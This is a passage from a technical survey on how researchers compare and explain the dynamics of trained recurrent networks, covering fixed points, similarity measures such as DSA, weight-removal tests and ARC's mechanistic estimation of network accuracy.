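They applied the method twice on each of three tasks, penalizing the second new network for similarity to both earlier ones. On context-dependent integration, all 40 ordinary networks used line attractors. The first penalized network used oscillations instead, and its fixed points were unstable. On the flip-flop, one penalized network had no fixed points near the eight memories, and the other had only unstable ones there. On MemoryPro, the first penalized network stored the angle in a rotating pattern. These networks also lacked the slow manifolds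 that Ságodi and colleagues found in all their solutions to similar memory tasks.

Ordinary networks usually did better under the training conditions, but some penalized networks did better outside them. The second penalized network was moderately better at integration and the flip-flop when the inputs were very noisy. On MemoryPro, the first penalized network was clearly better when noise was high and the delay took up most of the trial, but clearly worse when the delay was short. The comparison involves only two penalized networks per task and many test conditions, so it doesn't show that the penalized networks' solutions are more robust in general.

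It shows that a mechanism can appear in every ordinary network even if the task doesn't require it. The agreement among the 40 integration networks could therefore depend on the training method as well as the task.

### Reusing the same parts

Networks can share parts even when their overall arrangements of fixed points differ. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, looked for such parts within single networks trained on up to 15 tasks. They define a dynamical motif as a pattern of dynamics around a set of fixed points that performs one computation, such as storing an angle or making a choice.

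They began with a network trained only on MemoryPro, which has a ring attractor during the delay and another during the response. To test whether these are the same ring, they changed the input gradually from its delay value to its response value:

$$x_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,x_{delay} + \alpha\,x_{response}$$

The search found a ring at every step of 0.05 in $\alpha$. Across these steps, the ring rotated smoothly from a position the readout couldn't detect to one it could. The network therefore doesn't need to copy the angle from one memory to another.

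The same method showed how a network shares a ring between two tasks. MemoryPro requires a response in the direction of the stimulus, and MemoryAnti requires one in the opposite direction. While the stimulus is on, the network has two stable fixed points with an unstable one between them. The input that specifies the task moves the unstable point, so the state goes to a different stable point in each task. After that, both tasks use the same ring.

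Networks shared motifs even when they were almost ten times larger and trained without noise. Driscoll and colleagues had expected that the smaller networks might share motifs because they had few units. In networks whose units could have only positive activity, clusters of units implemented the motifs, and disabling a cluster impaired the tasks that depended on it.

The networks consistently reused fixed points across tasks, but the configuration of those points varied between networks. These results therefore support the claim that networks trained on these tasks tend to reuse a ring attractor, but not that they all have the same fixed-point graph.

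### Individuals that decide in different ways

Animals can also reach the same decisions by different mechanisms. In *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, rats performed an auditory version of Mante and colleagues' monkey task. They judged either the location or the pitch of a series of clicks, depending on a cue.

If the decision builds up along a line attractor, the lasting effect of a click is $s \cdot i$, where $i$ is the displacement it causes and $s$ is the selection vector (the slow mode's left eigenvector). The click must have a larger effect when it is relevant. The difference between the two contexts splits exactly into two terms:

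$$\Delta(s \cdot i) = \bar{s}\cdot\Delta i + \Delta s\cdot\bar{i}$$

The bars denote averages over the contexts, and $\Delta$ denotes the difference between the contexts. The first term comes from a change in the input and the second from a change in the recurrent dynamics. The change in the input can be parallel or perpendicular to the line attractor, so there are three pure mechanisms in total. Any network that meets the assumptions uses some combination of them.

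The earlier two-unit integrator can illustrate all three. Its line attractor is the first unit's axis, so the first entry of $i$ is the immediate movement along the line:

| What the context changes | Relevant: $s$, $i$ | Irrelevant: $s$, $i$ | Immediate movement | Lasting movement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selection vector | (1, 1), (1, 1) | (1, −1), (1, 1) | 1 or 1 | 2 or 0 |
| Input, perpendicular to the line | (1, 1), (1, 1) | (1, 1), (1, −1) | 1 or 1 | 2 or 0 |
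| Input, parallel to the line | (1, 1), (2, 0) | (1, 1), (0, 0) | 2 or 0 | 2 or 0 |

The three mechanisms have the same lasting effect, so accuracy alone can't distinguish them. Timing separates only the last one from the others, because its contexts differ as soon as the click arrives. In the other two, the difference develops gradually.

The researchers recorded from seven rats and found substantial differences between individuals, even though all performed well. Differences in neural activity were linked to differences in behaviour, as the theory predicted. The researchers could build artificial networks with any combination of the three mechanisms, but ordinary gradient-based training produced only a small part of this range. Agreement among trained networks is therefore poor evidence that animals all use the same mechanism.

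### How many networks to examine

If a fraction $f$ of training runs produces an alternative solution, the chance that $n$ independent runs all miss it is $(1-f)^n$. To have a 95% chance of seeing the alternative at least once, an analyst needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-f)}$$

| Frequency of the alternative | Seeds needed |
| --- | --- |
| 25% | 11 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

A reasonable minimum is 30 seeds for each configuration, or 60 if an alternative solution that appears in one run out of 20 would matter. The analyst should classify every network that learns the task, including those with an unusual number of fixed points. The analyst should also test each network under conditions that were not used in training, such as longer delays and missing inputs.

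More seeds can't replace changes to the set-up, as the GRU solution that never appeared in 400 vanilla networks shows. These changes are the most useful to try:

| Change | Reason to try it |
| --- | --- |
| Gated instead of vanilla units | Some solutions are common in only one architecture |
| ReLU instead of tanh | Line attractors differed between the two |
| Longer delay | Kurtkaya and colleagues found that slow points gave way to limit cycles |
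| Higher learning rate | It had the same effect in their networks |
| Weaker feature learning | Dynamics become more varied |
| Stronger penalty on activity relative to weights | Stable fixed points can disappear, as Qian and Pehlevan found in their 2026 study |
| Different times at which the network must give an output | This may explain why some tasks have more uniform solutions |

Changing one setting at a time gives eight configurations including the original, or 240 networks with 30 seeds each. Training that many is practical if the networks are small, but this approach can miss solutions that appear only when two settings change together.

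If the same mechanism appears in every network examined, it's fair to claim that ordinary training on the task produces it. Claiming that the task requires the mechanism takes a proof, or at least a serious attempt to train networks without it, for example with similarity-penalized training. A single network that performs the task another way refutes the claim, but a failed attempt to train one supports it only weakly, because the penalty may have made the task harder to learn.

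## Measuring how similar two networks' dynamics are

Comparing fixed points one network at a time is practical only for small collections. A set of 240 networks has 28,680 pairs, so researchers also want a distance they can compute from recorded activity.

### Why geometric measures can mislead

The older measures compare the shapes that the states trace out. Let the matrices $X$ and $Y$ hold two networks' states on the same trials, with one row per moment and one column per unit. Procrustes analysis rotates one set of states as close as possible to the other and measures the remaining distance. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds pairs of directions, one in each network, along which activity is most strongly correlated. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) asks whether moments that are similar in one network are also similar in the other. After subtracting each unit's average, its linear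 version is

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{|X^TY|^2}{|X^TX|\,|Y^TY|}$$

The score is 1 for identical shapes, whatever their rotation and overall size, and 0 for states with nothing in common.

CKA and Procrustes give most weight to the directions with the most variance, which may reflect the input more than the computation. Suppose a network has to remember the previous input $m$ while it receives a new input $u$, where $u$ and $m$ are uncorrelated and have variance 1. One trained network has the state $(10u, m)$ and another has $(u, 10m)$. An untrained network passes on only the current input and has the state $(10u, 0)$. CKA is 0.02 between the two trained networks but 1.00 between the first trained network and the untrained one.

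Plain CCA avoids this mistake because it ignores scale. A common variant, SVCCA, first discards low-variance directions. If it keeps 99% of the variance, it drops $m$ from the first trained network and $u$ from the second, and finds no correlation between the two networks.

The same thing happens in real networks. In the 2019 survey, trained ReLU networks resembled untrained ReLU networks more than trained tanh networks. In *Geometry-Aware Similarity Metrics for Neural Representations on Riemannian and Statistical Manifolds*, Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino (2026) trained RNNs and state space models to remember two angles. Representational similarity analysis, a close relative of CKA, rated a trained RNN as equally similar to trained and untrained state space models.

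These measures also ignore the order of events. Shuffling the rows of $X$ and $Y$ in the same way doesn't change the scores, so the measures can't detect when two networks visit the same states under different rules.

### Topological conjugacy as the ideal test

Topological conjugacy, which the Hartman–Grobman theorem guarantees near most fixed points, can also relate two whole networks. If their updates are $f$ and $g$, the continuous, invertible relabelling $\varphi$ must satisfy

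$$\varphi(f(h)) = g(\varphi(h))$$

for every state $h$. Running the first network for a step and then relabelling gives the same state as relabelling first and then running the second. For example, $f(h) = h/2$ and $g(h) = h/8$ are conjugate through $\varphi(h) = h^3$.

The difficulty is that $\varphi$ is unknown. As Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026) explain in *Beyond DSA*, it could be any function in an infinite-dimensional space, and failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. If the two networks have different numbers of fixed points, that would prove no such function exists, but only if the analyst has found all the fixed points.

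Conjugacy is also all or nothing. If the weights of Ságodi and colleagues' two-unit integrator change by 1%, the network is no longer conjugate to the original, even though its memory hardly changes over ten time units. A practical measure has to allow for degrees of similarity.

### Replacing each network with a linear system

In 2023, Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues, in *Beyond Geometry*, introduced Dynamical Similarity Analysis (DSA), which fits a linear system to each network's activity and compares the two linear systems. Its justification comes from the Koopman operator, which acts on functions of the state (observables) instead of the state itself. Applied to an observable $u$, it gives the value that $u$ will have one step later:

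$$(Ku)(h) = u(f(h))$$

$K$ is linear even when $f$ isn't, because the next value of a sum of observables is the sum of their next values. A complete description usually needs infinitely many observables, but sometimes a few are enough. For example, a system might update $x$ to $0.9x$ and $y$ to $0.5y + x^2$. If we add $z = x^2$ as a third variable, the updates become $0.9x$, $0.5y + z$ and $0.81z$, which are all linear.

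DSA uses past values of the activity as its extra observables, an approach called delay embedding. If a unit's activity is $\cos(\omega t)$, its current value doesn't show whether it is rising or falling. Two successive values do, and they predict the next one exactly and linearly:

$$h_{t+1} = 2\cos(\omega)\,h_t - h_{t-1}$$

Takens' theorem (1981) extends this idea to nonlinear systems. With enough delays, a partial recording generally determines the state of the whole system up to a smooth change of coordinates.

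The method has five steps:

1. Record both networks at evenly spaced times.
2. Replace each state with a stack of delayed copies, $(h_t, h_{t-\tau}, \dots, h_{t-p\tau})$.
3. Use a singular value decomposition to reduce the stacks to $r$ uncorrelated coordinates $v_t$ with equal variance. This rescaling is called whitening.
4. Fit a matrix $A$ to each network by least squares, so that $v_{t+1} \approx Av_t$.
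5. Find the rotation or reflection $C$ that brings the two matrices closest together:

$$d(A_X, A_Y) = \min_{C\ \text{orthogonal}} |A_X - C A_Y C^{-1}|_F$$

The Frobenius norm $|\cdot|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. $C$ appears on both sides of $A_Y$ because the states entering and leaving $A_Y$ must both be in the new coordinates. Ostrow and colleagues find $C$ by gradient descent, which can stop at a local minimum and overestimate the distance. They also use an angular version of the distance, which runs from 0 to $\pi$.

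### Tests on known cases

Ostrow and colleagues tried DSA on systems whose relationship they already knew:

| Systems | Delays | Rank $r$ | DSA result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 240 flip-flop networks with four architectures | 75 | 100 | Distances near 0 |
| Ring attractor with an increasingly narrow bump of activity | 10 | 1,000 | 0.05 to 0.12 |
| Line attractor whose ends gradually join into a ring | 10 | 100 | Near 0 until about 90% joined, then almost π/2 |
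| Three noisy decision networks with the same average trajectories | 100 | 50 | Almost perfect separation of the three types |

Procrustes analysis grouped the flip-flop networks by architecture, gave scores that changed as the bump narrowed, and couldn't reliably separate the decision networks. The flip-flop result is the weakest evidence for DSA, because a measure that rated all networks as similar would also pass this test. The test would be harder if it included flip-flop networks with another mechanism, such as those Qian and Pehlevan trained with a similarity penalty.

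The decision networks provide such a contrast. One has two attractors, one has a line attractor and one has a single attractor, with inputs chosen to make their average trajectories match. Noise pushes the state off its average path, and each network responds differently. DSA therefore needs single trials, because averaging them first would remove the differences that separate these networks.

### A relabelling that changes the distance

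Consider two linear networks with these matrices:

$$A_X = \begin{pmatrix}0.9&0\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_Y = \begin{pmatrix}0.9&-0.4\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

The two systems are the same under the relabelling $(a, b) \to (a+b, b)$, which is a shear, yet the formula in step 5 gives a distance of about 0.31. Part of this distance comes from the antisymmetric parts of the matrices, which have size 0 for $A_X$ and 0.28 for $A_Y$, because a rotation can't change that size. The rest comes from the symmetric parts, which have different eigenvalues.

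The distance between $A_X$ and a network with eigenvalues 0.6 and 0.5 is only 0.30, even though that network's slowest mode has a time constant of 2 steps instead of 9. By this measure, a network with a much shorter memory is closer to the original than an exact copy in different coordinates is.

Whitening solves the problem if the two networks go through corresponding trials and $r$ is large enough to keep every direction. It then turns any linear relabelling into a rotation, and the distance falls to zero. With a smaller $r$, the decomposition keeps only the directions of highest variance, and a shear changes which directions those are.

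Whitening also makes the fitted matrix depend on the states that the trials visit. Suppose an analyst records the first network twice, once with its two units uncorrelated and once with a correlation of 0.71 between them. After whitening, the two fitted matrices are again 0.31 apart, although they come from the same network.

Even with whitening, nonlinear relabellings can raise the DSA distance between conjugate systems. Godara and colleagues took a simple system that contracts towards one point and relabelled it with increasingly wavy functions. With 100 delays and a rank of 20, the DSA distance divided by the square root of the rank rose from zero to between 0.5 and 0.8, though every version was conjugate to the original.

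Two systems can also have a small distance without being conjugate. Godara and colleagues give the example of two systems that shift infinite sequences of symbols by one place at each step, one using two symbols and the other three. An orthogonal transformation turns one Koopman operator into the other, so an ideal version of DSA would give a distance of zero. But the first system has two fixed points, the sequences that repeat a single symbol, and the second has three, so they can't be conjugate.

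Ostrow and colleagues note that $C$ could range over all invertible matrices if the only aim is to detect conjugacy. The sheared pair would then score zero, but the score would no longer be a proper distance, which clustering methods often need. It would still miss nonlinear relabellings that the delay embedding doesn't make linear.

### What later methods change

*Fast dynamical similarity analysis* (Behrad, Ostrow and colleagues, 2025) introduces fastDSA, a faster version of DSA. It chooses the rank automatically by discarding singular values below a threshold derived from random matrix theory. On a three-dimensional chaotic system observed through 128 variables, it found the correct rank under moderate noise. It also offers three faster ways to search for $C$. Since the search still targets orthogonal matrices, fastDSA has the same problem with shears as DSA.

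In *Comparing Dynamical Models Through Diffeomorphic Vector Field Alignment*, Chen, Vedovati and colleagues (2025) use a method called DFORM, which trains a neural network to learn a smooth, invertible map from one system's state space to the other's. They then average the cosine of the angle between the mapped velocities of one system and the velocities of the other. They do this in both directions and take the lower average as the score. A score of 1 means that the trajectories match, though the speeds along them may differ. For two oscillators with differently shaped limit cycles, the average cosine in one direction was 0.904 with a linear map and 0.971 with a nonlinear one.

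DFORM needs the equations of both systems, so researchers must first fit a model to any brain recordings they want to compare. The two systems must also have the same number of dimensions, although a variant can match a large network to a small template. In one test, this variant found a saddle limit cycle in an 18-dimensional system, which neither simulation nor a search for fixed points would reveal. The largest comparison, between two 100-dimensional systems, took about 20 minutes on one graphics processor. At that rate, the 28,680 pairs in the flip-flop test would take more than a year, compared with ten days for DSA at 30 seconds a pair.

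The training can also produce a wrong map, because many maps align the Jacobians near a fixed point equally well, and some of them misplace the other fixed points. Chen and colleagues therefore repeat the training from several starting points. They argue that the same ambiguity limits any method that aligns only linearized systems, including DSA.

Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino measure something other than conjugacy. Their metric similarity analysis (MSA) asks how much the state moves when a task variable, such as a remembered angle, changes slightly. If $J$ holds the derivatives of the state with respect to the task variables, the matrix $G = J^TJ$ (the pullback metric) gives the lengths and angles of these movements. For two networks, let $\lambda_{max}$ and $\lambda_{min}$ be the largest and smallest eigenvalues of $G_2^{-1}G_1$. The distance at one setting of the variables is

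$$d = 1 - \sqrt{\lambda_{min}/\lambda_{max}}$$

and MSA averages this over all settings. In the test with two remembered angles, it included time as a further variable and separated both the architectures and the trained from the untrained networks. DSA rated untrained RNNs as most similar to trained state space models. That looks like a failure of DSA, but the right ranking isn't certain, because linear state space models can't form the attractors that an RNN can use for this task.

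MSA requires access to the network's function and a known set of task variables. It is also sensitive to geometry by design. With the starting state as the task variable, the MSA distance between the original and its sheared copy is 0.62 at every step, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Conjugacy-based similarity analysis (CSA), which Godara and colleagues published in July 2026, keeps the Koopman matrices but restricts how they may be aligned. The analyst supplies a family of candidate relabellings. For each one, CSA computes the matrix $P$ that describes its effect on the observables, and then measures

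$$\frac{|PA_X - A_YP|_F}{|P|_F}$$

The score is the lowest value in the family. For the sheared pair, the family $(a,b) \to (a+\theta b, b)$ gives exactly zero at $\theta = 1$. CSA stayed below about 0.08 on the wavy relabellings.

In every experiment, however, the systems were one-dimensional and the family of candidate relabellings contained the true one. For a network with hundreds of units, an analyst would need a very flexible family, such as invertible neural networks, and a high score could simply mean that the family was too narrow. CSA therefore clarifies what to test, but it is not a ready replacement for DSA.

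### Tracking composed dynamics during learning

DSA can still be useful for ranking networks when the order can be predicted independently. In *Dynamical similarity analysis can identify compositional dynamics developing in RNNs*, Guilhot, Wójcik and colleagues (2024) based their prediction on Driscoll and colleagues' finding that networks build the dynamics for a compound task from the dynamics for its parts.

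One test of DSA compared networks with reference networks trained on a compound task without restrictions. Other networks were first trained on some or all of the subtasks, then learned the compound task by changing only their input weights. Networks trained on every subtask should resemble the reference most, then those trained on some, then untrained networks. With 72 networks per condition, DSA gave this order, but CKA and Procrustes did not.

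They also tracked the distances during training. As the reference networks learned the task, fully pretrained networks grew closer to them, while networks with no relevant pretraining started out similar and moved away. DSA didn't reliably distinguish between different amounts of partial pretraining. Pairs with more similar dynamics had more similar accuracy, but across 3,456 comparisons the distance explained only 12% of the variation in the accuracy gap.

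For Mamba, a modern state space model, most trained networks were about as close to the reference as untrained ones. Guilhot and colleagues suggest that training on such simple tasks leaves Mamba's hidden dynamics largely unchanged and mainly changes the later layers. DSA might also have missed small changes, so the suggestion needs a direct test, such as freezing the recurrent weights and training only those later layers.

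### Separating the network from its input

DSA attributes all activity to the network's own dynamics, even when inputs drive some of it. Suppose one unit keeps half of its value at each step and adds its input, so its true eigenvalue is 0.5. If the inputs are independent from step to step, a one-step fit gives 0.5. If each input is 0.9 times the last plus new noise, the fit gives 0.97, which makes the leaky unit look like a good integrator. Adding one delay to the fit recovers both 0.5 and 0.9, but doesn't show that 0.9 comes from the input.

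InputDSA fits the two parts separately, as $x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t$, where $u_t$ is the recorded input. Huang and Rajan (2026), in *InputDSA*, explain that it then compares the matrices

$$K = (B,\ AB,\ A^2B,\ \dots)$$

which trace how an input enters the state and spreads over later steps. After aligning them with a rotation, it reports separate distances for $A$ and $B$. A version for partial recordings separated systems by their input effects even when it observed only two of 1,000 dimensions. Fitting a system with 50 dimensions and 10,000 time points takes about a minute on a laptop. The alignment is still orthogonal, so shears remain a problem.

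An agent's actions affect what it receives next, so the choice of inputs needs care. *Analyzing the Dynamics of WSBM-based Echo State Networks using InputDSA* (2026) includes the previous action and reward in $u_t$ along with the current observation.

### Choosing settings and controls

**Delays.** *Comparing noisy neural population dynamics using optimal transport distances* (2024) warns that DSA captures nonlinear dynamics only with a suitable delay. Too few delays leave states ambiguous, and too many leave little of each trial to fit. Guilhot and colleagues used 33 delays spaced six steps apart, which reach back almost 200 steps, so a shorter trial would provide no data. A sensible method is to add delays until predictions on held-out trials stop improving. Those predictions should be compared with a baseline that assumes the state stays the same, because even that baseline has a high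 $R^2$ when a memory changes slowly.

**Rank.** Every network in a comparison needs the same rank. Too low a rank loses slow or weak modes, and too high a rank adds noise. The largest rank that any of the networks needs is a reasonable default, and fastDSA applies this rule to each pair. Reducing the activity with PCA first saves time, but it can remove low-variance directions that matter to the computation. Ostrow and colleagues used ten components for the flip-flop. Moderate changes to any of the settings should not change how the networks rank by similarity.

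The simplest way to handle inputs is to give all the networks identical trials. If that isn't possible, InputDSA is a better choice than DSA. Networks without internal noise should also start from slightly perturbed states, so that the data include their responses to displacements.

**Controls.** A distance has no meaning without others to compare it with. At least four are worth computing:

| Comparison | What the distance shows |
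| --- | --- |
| Two halves of one network's trials | Error from limited data |
| A network and a rotated copy | Failures of the optimizer, since the true distance is zero |
| A network and a sheared or smoothly distorted copy | How much a change of coordinates alone can add |
| Networks built with different attractors, and untrained networks | Whether the measure detects real differences |

The distance between two trained networks is evidence that their mechanisms differ only if it is larger than the distance between a network and its distorted copy. To be evidence that they share a mechanism, it must be smaller than the distance between a trained and an untrained network. If either condition fails, the analyst has to compare the networks' fixed points, modes and responses to inputs directly.

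## Testing whether an explanation is complete

A distance between two networks can't show whether an explanation of either one is right. An explanation has to predict something, and the predictions can be more or less demanding. In roughly rising order of strength, analysts can use five tests:

| Test | What the explanation has to predict |
| --- | --- |
| New input | What the network does on inputs unlike those used to build the explanation |
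| Push across a boundary | Which pushes switch the network's answer, and how large they must be |
| Weight removal | Which weights the network can lose without harm |
| Replacement | The network's whole output, when a reduced model runs in its place |
| Error rate | How often the network fails, from its weights alone |

An explanation should at least be tested on new inputs, because very different models can fit the same activity. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) describes an automated search for models of a simulated zebrafish. The search found models with state-of-the-art accuracy on ordinary test data, but these models failed on new kinds of stimuli. Giving the search information about the fish's neural wiring was enough to recover the mechanism.

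An analyst can test a boundary more sharply than Sussillo and Barak did with their flip-flop pulses by adding a push that should not switch the network. Near a saddle with one unstable mode, the boundary is perpendicular to that mode's left eigenvector, so a push along this eigenvector should switch the network, while an equally large push perpendicular to it should not.

The replacement test is harder to pass because small errors feed into later steps, and the linear systems for the moving-average network passed it only in part. But a model fitted to the activity can also pass without working the way the network does, so the other tests are still needed.

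### Removing weights

In *Task-Restricted Symmetries in Recurrent Weight Space*, published in June 2026, Dräger removed parts of the recurrent weights of trained tanh networks. The method uses the Schur decomposition again, this time on the weight matrix:

$$W^{hh} = Q(B+N)Q^T$$

$Q$ is a rotation or reflection, $B$ contains the eigenvalues in small diagonal blocks, and $N$ contains the one-way couplings between blocks. Dräger called a block "leading" if its eigenvalue's magnitude was at least 90% of the largest, and sorted the couplings into three sets: those among the leading blocks, those among the other blocks, and those from the other blocks to the leading ones.

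Setting any of these couplings to zero does not change the eigenvalues of $W^{hh}$. If those eigenvalues were the whole explanation, none of the three sets of couplings would matter.

In the copy task, a network reads eight patterns of eight signs and then replays them without input for 128 steps. Guessing gets half the signs right. For the other three tasks, the error is the squared error divided by the target's variance, so always outputting the target's average gives an error of 1. Before any removal, the average error on each of these tasks was about 0.01 or less.

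| Couplings removed | Copy: accuracy | Flip-flop: added error | Sine wave: added error | Integration: added error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Among the other blocks | 1.00 | 0.05 | 2.08 | 0.94 |
| From the other blocks to the leading ones | 0.64 | 0.09 | 1.73 | 0.37 |

The couplings among the other blocks were useless to this copy network but essential for generating sine waves. Removing the couplings among the leading blocks lowered copy accuracy to 0.88 but hardly affected the flip-flop or sine-wave tasks. The couplings from the other blocks to the leading ones mattered on every task in the table, but not in a second copy network. Training had kept that network's weight matrix normal, so it had almost no couplings to remove, and its accuracy stayed at 1.00. Therefore, no set was safe to remove from every network.

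The evidence comes from two copy networks and three networks for each of the other tasks. Dräger also notes that a removal can be harmless because the network's activity never enters the directions involved, so a harmless removal supports an explanation only for the inputs tested. If a removal does harm, the explanation left something out, though it helps to check that removing a random set of weights of the same total size does less damage.

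### Estimating accuracy without running the network

The most demanding test comes from *AlgZoo*, a collection of small RNNs and transformers that the Alignment Research Center released in January 2026. The models have between 8 and 1,408 parameters and perform simple algorithmic tasks. The center defines explaining a model as producing a "mechanistic estimate" of its accuracy (strictly, of its training loss), which is a number deduced from the model's structure rather than measured on sample inputs.

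Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, says that ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic". Its working rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles seen behaviour. This also applies to parts of a network, so two units can't be assumed to be correlated just because they were correlated on 100 samples. By this rule, the Jacobian at a fixed point is mechanistic, but a decoder trained on recorded states is not.

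One of the two ways the center judges an estimate is to compare its squared error with that of random sampling for the same amount of computation. Sampling is hard to beat because it needs few runs. If a network is right 95.3% of the time, about 450 runs are enough to estimate its accuracy to within about one percentage point.

The other way is surprise accounting, which measures in bits how much coincidence remains. It counts every check in the explanation that could have come out differently, plus whatever is still surprising about the accuracy given the explanation. The center considers a model fully understood if the total is no more than the number of bits of optimization used to select the model.

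### The 10-parameter network

The case study is a family of ReLU networks that read $n$ numbers one at a time and output the position of the second-largest. The numbers come from a standard normal distribution. After the last input, the network gives each position a score. A network with $d$ units has $d + d^2 + nd$ parameters.

The smallest network has two units and reads two numbers, $x$ and then $y$, so it has to pick the smaller. An ideal version is easy to build by hand. Its units hold $\max(x,0)$ and $\max(-x,0)$ after the first step, and $\max(y-x,0)$ and $\max(x-y,0)$ after the second. Subtracting the second unit from the first then gives $y-x$, which is positive exactly when $x$ is smaller.

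The trained network has weights with the same signs but slightly different sizes. The sign of $x$ determines which unit is active after the first step, and after the second step either unit or both can be active. These cases divide the plane of possible inputs into six regions. In each region, the second position's score minus the first's has the form $ax - by$, with $a$ and $b$ positive.

In four of the regions, only one unit is active at the end, and checking which of $a$ and $b$ is larger proves that the answer is always right. The line $x = y$ runs through the other two. There $a$ and $b$ differ by about one part in 2,048, which tilts the network's decision boundary away from that line by about 1/4,096 of a radian on each side of the origin. Since normal inputs are equally likely in every direction, the error rate is the tilted part of the full circle:

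$$\frac{2 \times 1/4096}{2\pi} \approx \frac{1}{13{,}000}$$

This is very close to the measured rate. The calculation takes a handful of operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs.

The surprise totals about 40 bits: 14 for the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 for comparing $a$ and $b$ in the four safe regions, and 22 for their near-equality in the other two. The Alignment Research Center considers this a full understanding because training plausibly needed about as many bits to make the coefficients match. That comparison is the weak part of the argument, since nobody has measured how many bits training used.

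### From 32 parameters to 432

The next network has four units, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. It has too many regions for a case-by-case check to count as an explanation. The center's researchers used approximate symmetries in the weights to reduce the work. For instance, if swapping two units barely changes a network, one calculation can cover all the regions that differ only by the swap. Their estimates are roughly as efficient as sampling. They believe they more or less fully understand this network, the largest for which they make that claim, though they are less sure than for the smaller one.

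The 432-parameter network has 16 units, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps, so the researchers looked for units with recognizable jobs instead. Two units, $u$ and $v$, approximately follow

$$u_t = \max(0,\,u_{t-1}+v_{t-1}), \qquad v_t = \max(0,\,x_t-u_{t-1}-v_{t-1})$$

With inputs 1, 3 and 2, the pair goes through (0, 1), (1, 2) and (3, 0). The sums are 1, 3 and 3, which match the largest input so far at each step, and $u$ holds that maximum one step late.

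Three more units build on this pair. One holds the gap between the running maximum and the current input. The other two hold similar gaps but leave one recent number out of the maximum. These "leave-one-out" maxima are useful because leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest. The researchers hand-built a 22-unit network that computes all ten leave-one-out maxima and is right 99% of the time.

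The researchers couldn't turn this into an estimate of the trained network's accuracy. The five units they had decoded have few strong connections, but most of the other 11 are densely connected. Most of the trained units had no known counterpart in the hand-built network. They had also rounded the weights, and rounding errors matter more in more complex units. The hand-built network has an error rate of about 1% and the trained one 4.7%, so describing the trained network as a version of this design wouldn't account for most of its errors.

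The center challenged others to estimate this network's accuracy as efficiently as sampling does. A single estimate could be right by luck, so the center suggests adding noise to the weights and averaging the estimation method's squared error over many noisy versions of the network.

Two readers studied the network soon afterwards. One found that the recurrent input to four units is close to a weighted sum of the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with weights that depend on how long ago the largest arrived. This approximation fits the activity with an $R^2$ of 0.992, but it leaves out ten units and doesn't explain how the network tracks the position of the second-largest number.

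The other reader, Keane, found that the state follows a spiral over time and that the readout converts its phase into a position. A smaller offset, about a quarter of the size, indicates whether the largest number came before or after the second-largest. Keane then worked out which units are active at each step, reducing the network to a separate linear map for each of the 90 ordered pairs of positions.

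Keane also found that the network is right every time if all inputs except the two largest are set to zero. The errors therefore seem to come from the other eight inputs, which the linear maps leave out. Neither reader had derived the error rate from the weights.

### Main behaviour and rare errors

A fixed-point explanation can sometimes pass the error-rate test. The one-unit memory with $w = 2$, storing −0.96, switches if a one-step pulse exceeds about 1.915. If the pulses meant to switch it average 3, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 0.3, we can calculate without a simulation that about one in 6,700 will be too weak.

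The error rate is much harder to predict in a network of 1,000 units, where the boundary is a curved surface with 999 dimensions. The saddle's modes describe this surface only near the saddle, while the error rate depends on the whole surface and on how often noisy trajectories cross it. The saddle can therefore correctly explain how the network switches without being enough to predict how often it fails.

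The reason for the stricter standard is safety. Winer wants to estimate how often an AI system would do something catastrophic, even when it has never done so in any test. Sampling doesn't work for events this rare, and an explanation of typical behaviour may not help either.

In May 2026, the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reported estimates for feedforward networks with random weights and four hidden layers of 256 units. Some matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation. For rare events, the method sometimes estimated probabilities to within 30% even when they were a hundred times smaller than sampling could detect with similar computation. But it relies on the weights being random. Training creates specific dependencies between units, and the method can't yet identify which ones to track.

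However, the error rate has two weaknesses as a test of understanding. When a network is small and often wrong, sampling takes so little compute that failing to beat it is weak evidence about whether an explanation is good. A long calculation could also produce the right error rate without giving a person any insight into the network. Surprise accounting is meant to penalize such calculations, but the Alignment Research Center says its approach may not be "interpretability".

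Other researchers set a much lower standard for understanding a network. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, says that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. This is compatible with the center's failure with 432 parameters, because knowing what a neuron responds to is far from enough to deduce how often the network is right.

The first four tests are probably enough to support a claim about how a network normally does its task. A claim that the network will rarely fail needs the fifth test, or at least a weaker version in which the analyst predicts which inputs will cause errors and runs them to check. For example, if the other eight numbers cause the 432-parameter network's errors, it should make more mistakes when the third-largest number is close to the second-largest.

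## Choosing between dynamical analysis and circuit analysis

The explanations tested so far mostly describe how a network's whole state changes over time. Researchers who study transformers, the architecture behind most large language models, usually explain a network by its parts instead. They look for circuits, which are small sets of connected components that each carry out one computation.

### How circuit analysis works

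A transformer keeps a separate vector for every token (word, word fragment or symbol) in its input, and each layer updates these vectors with two kinds of component. Attention heads bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which contain the model's neurons, process each token's vector separately. An attention head gives token $j$ the weight

$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

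and outputs $\sum_j \alpha_j v_j$. The score $s_j$ measures how well token $j$ matches the current token under the head's trained weights, and $v_j$ is the information that the head copies from it. Each head and MLP adds its output to the existing vector, so the input to any later component is a sum of contributions that an analyst can separate.

The analyst identifies features, usually directions in these vectors that represent something, and traces which components write and read each one. The analyst then tests the result with activation patching, which includes the interchange interventions described earlier. This involves copying one component's activation from one run into another and checking whether the output changes as predicted.

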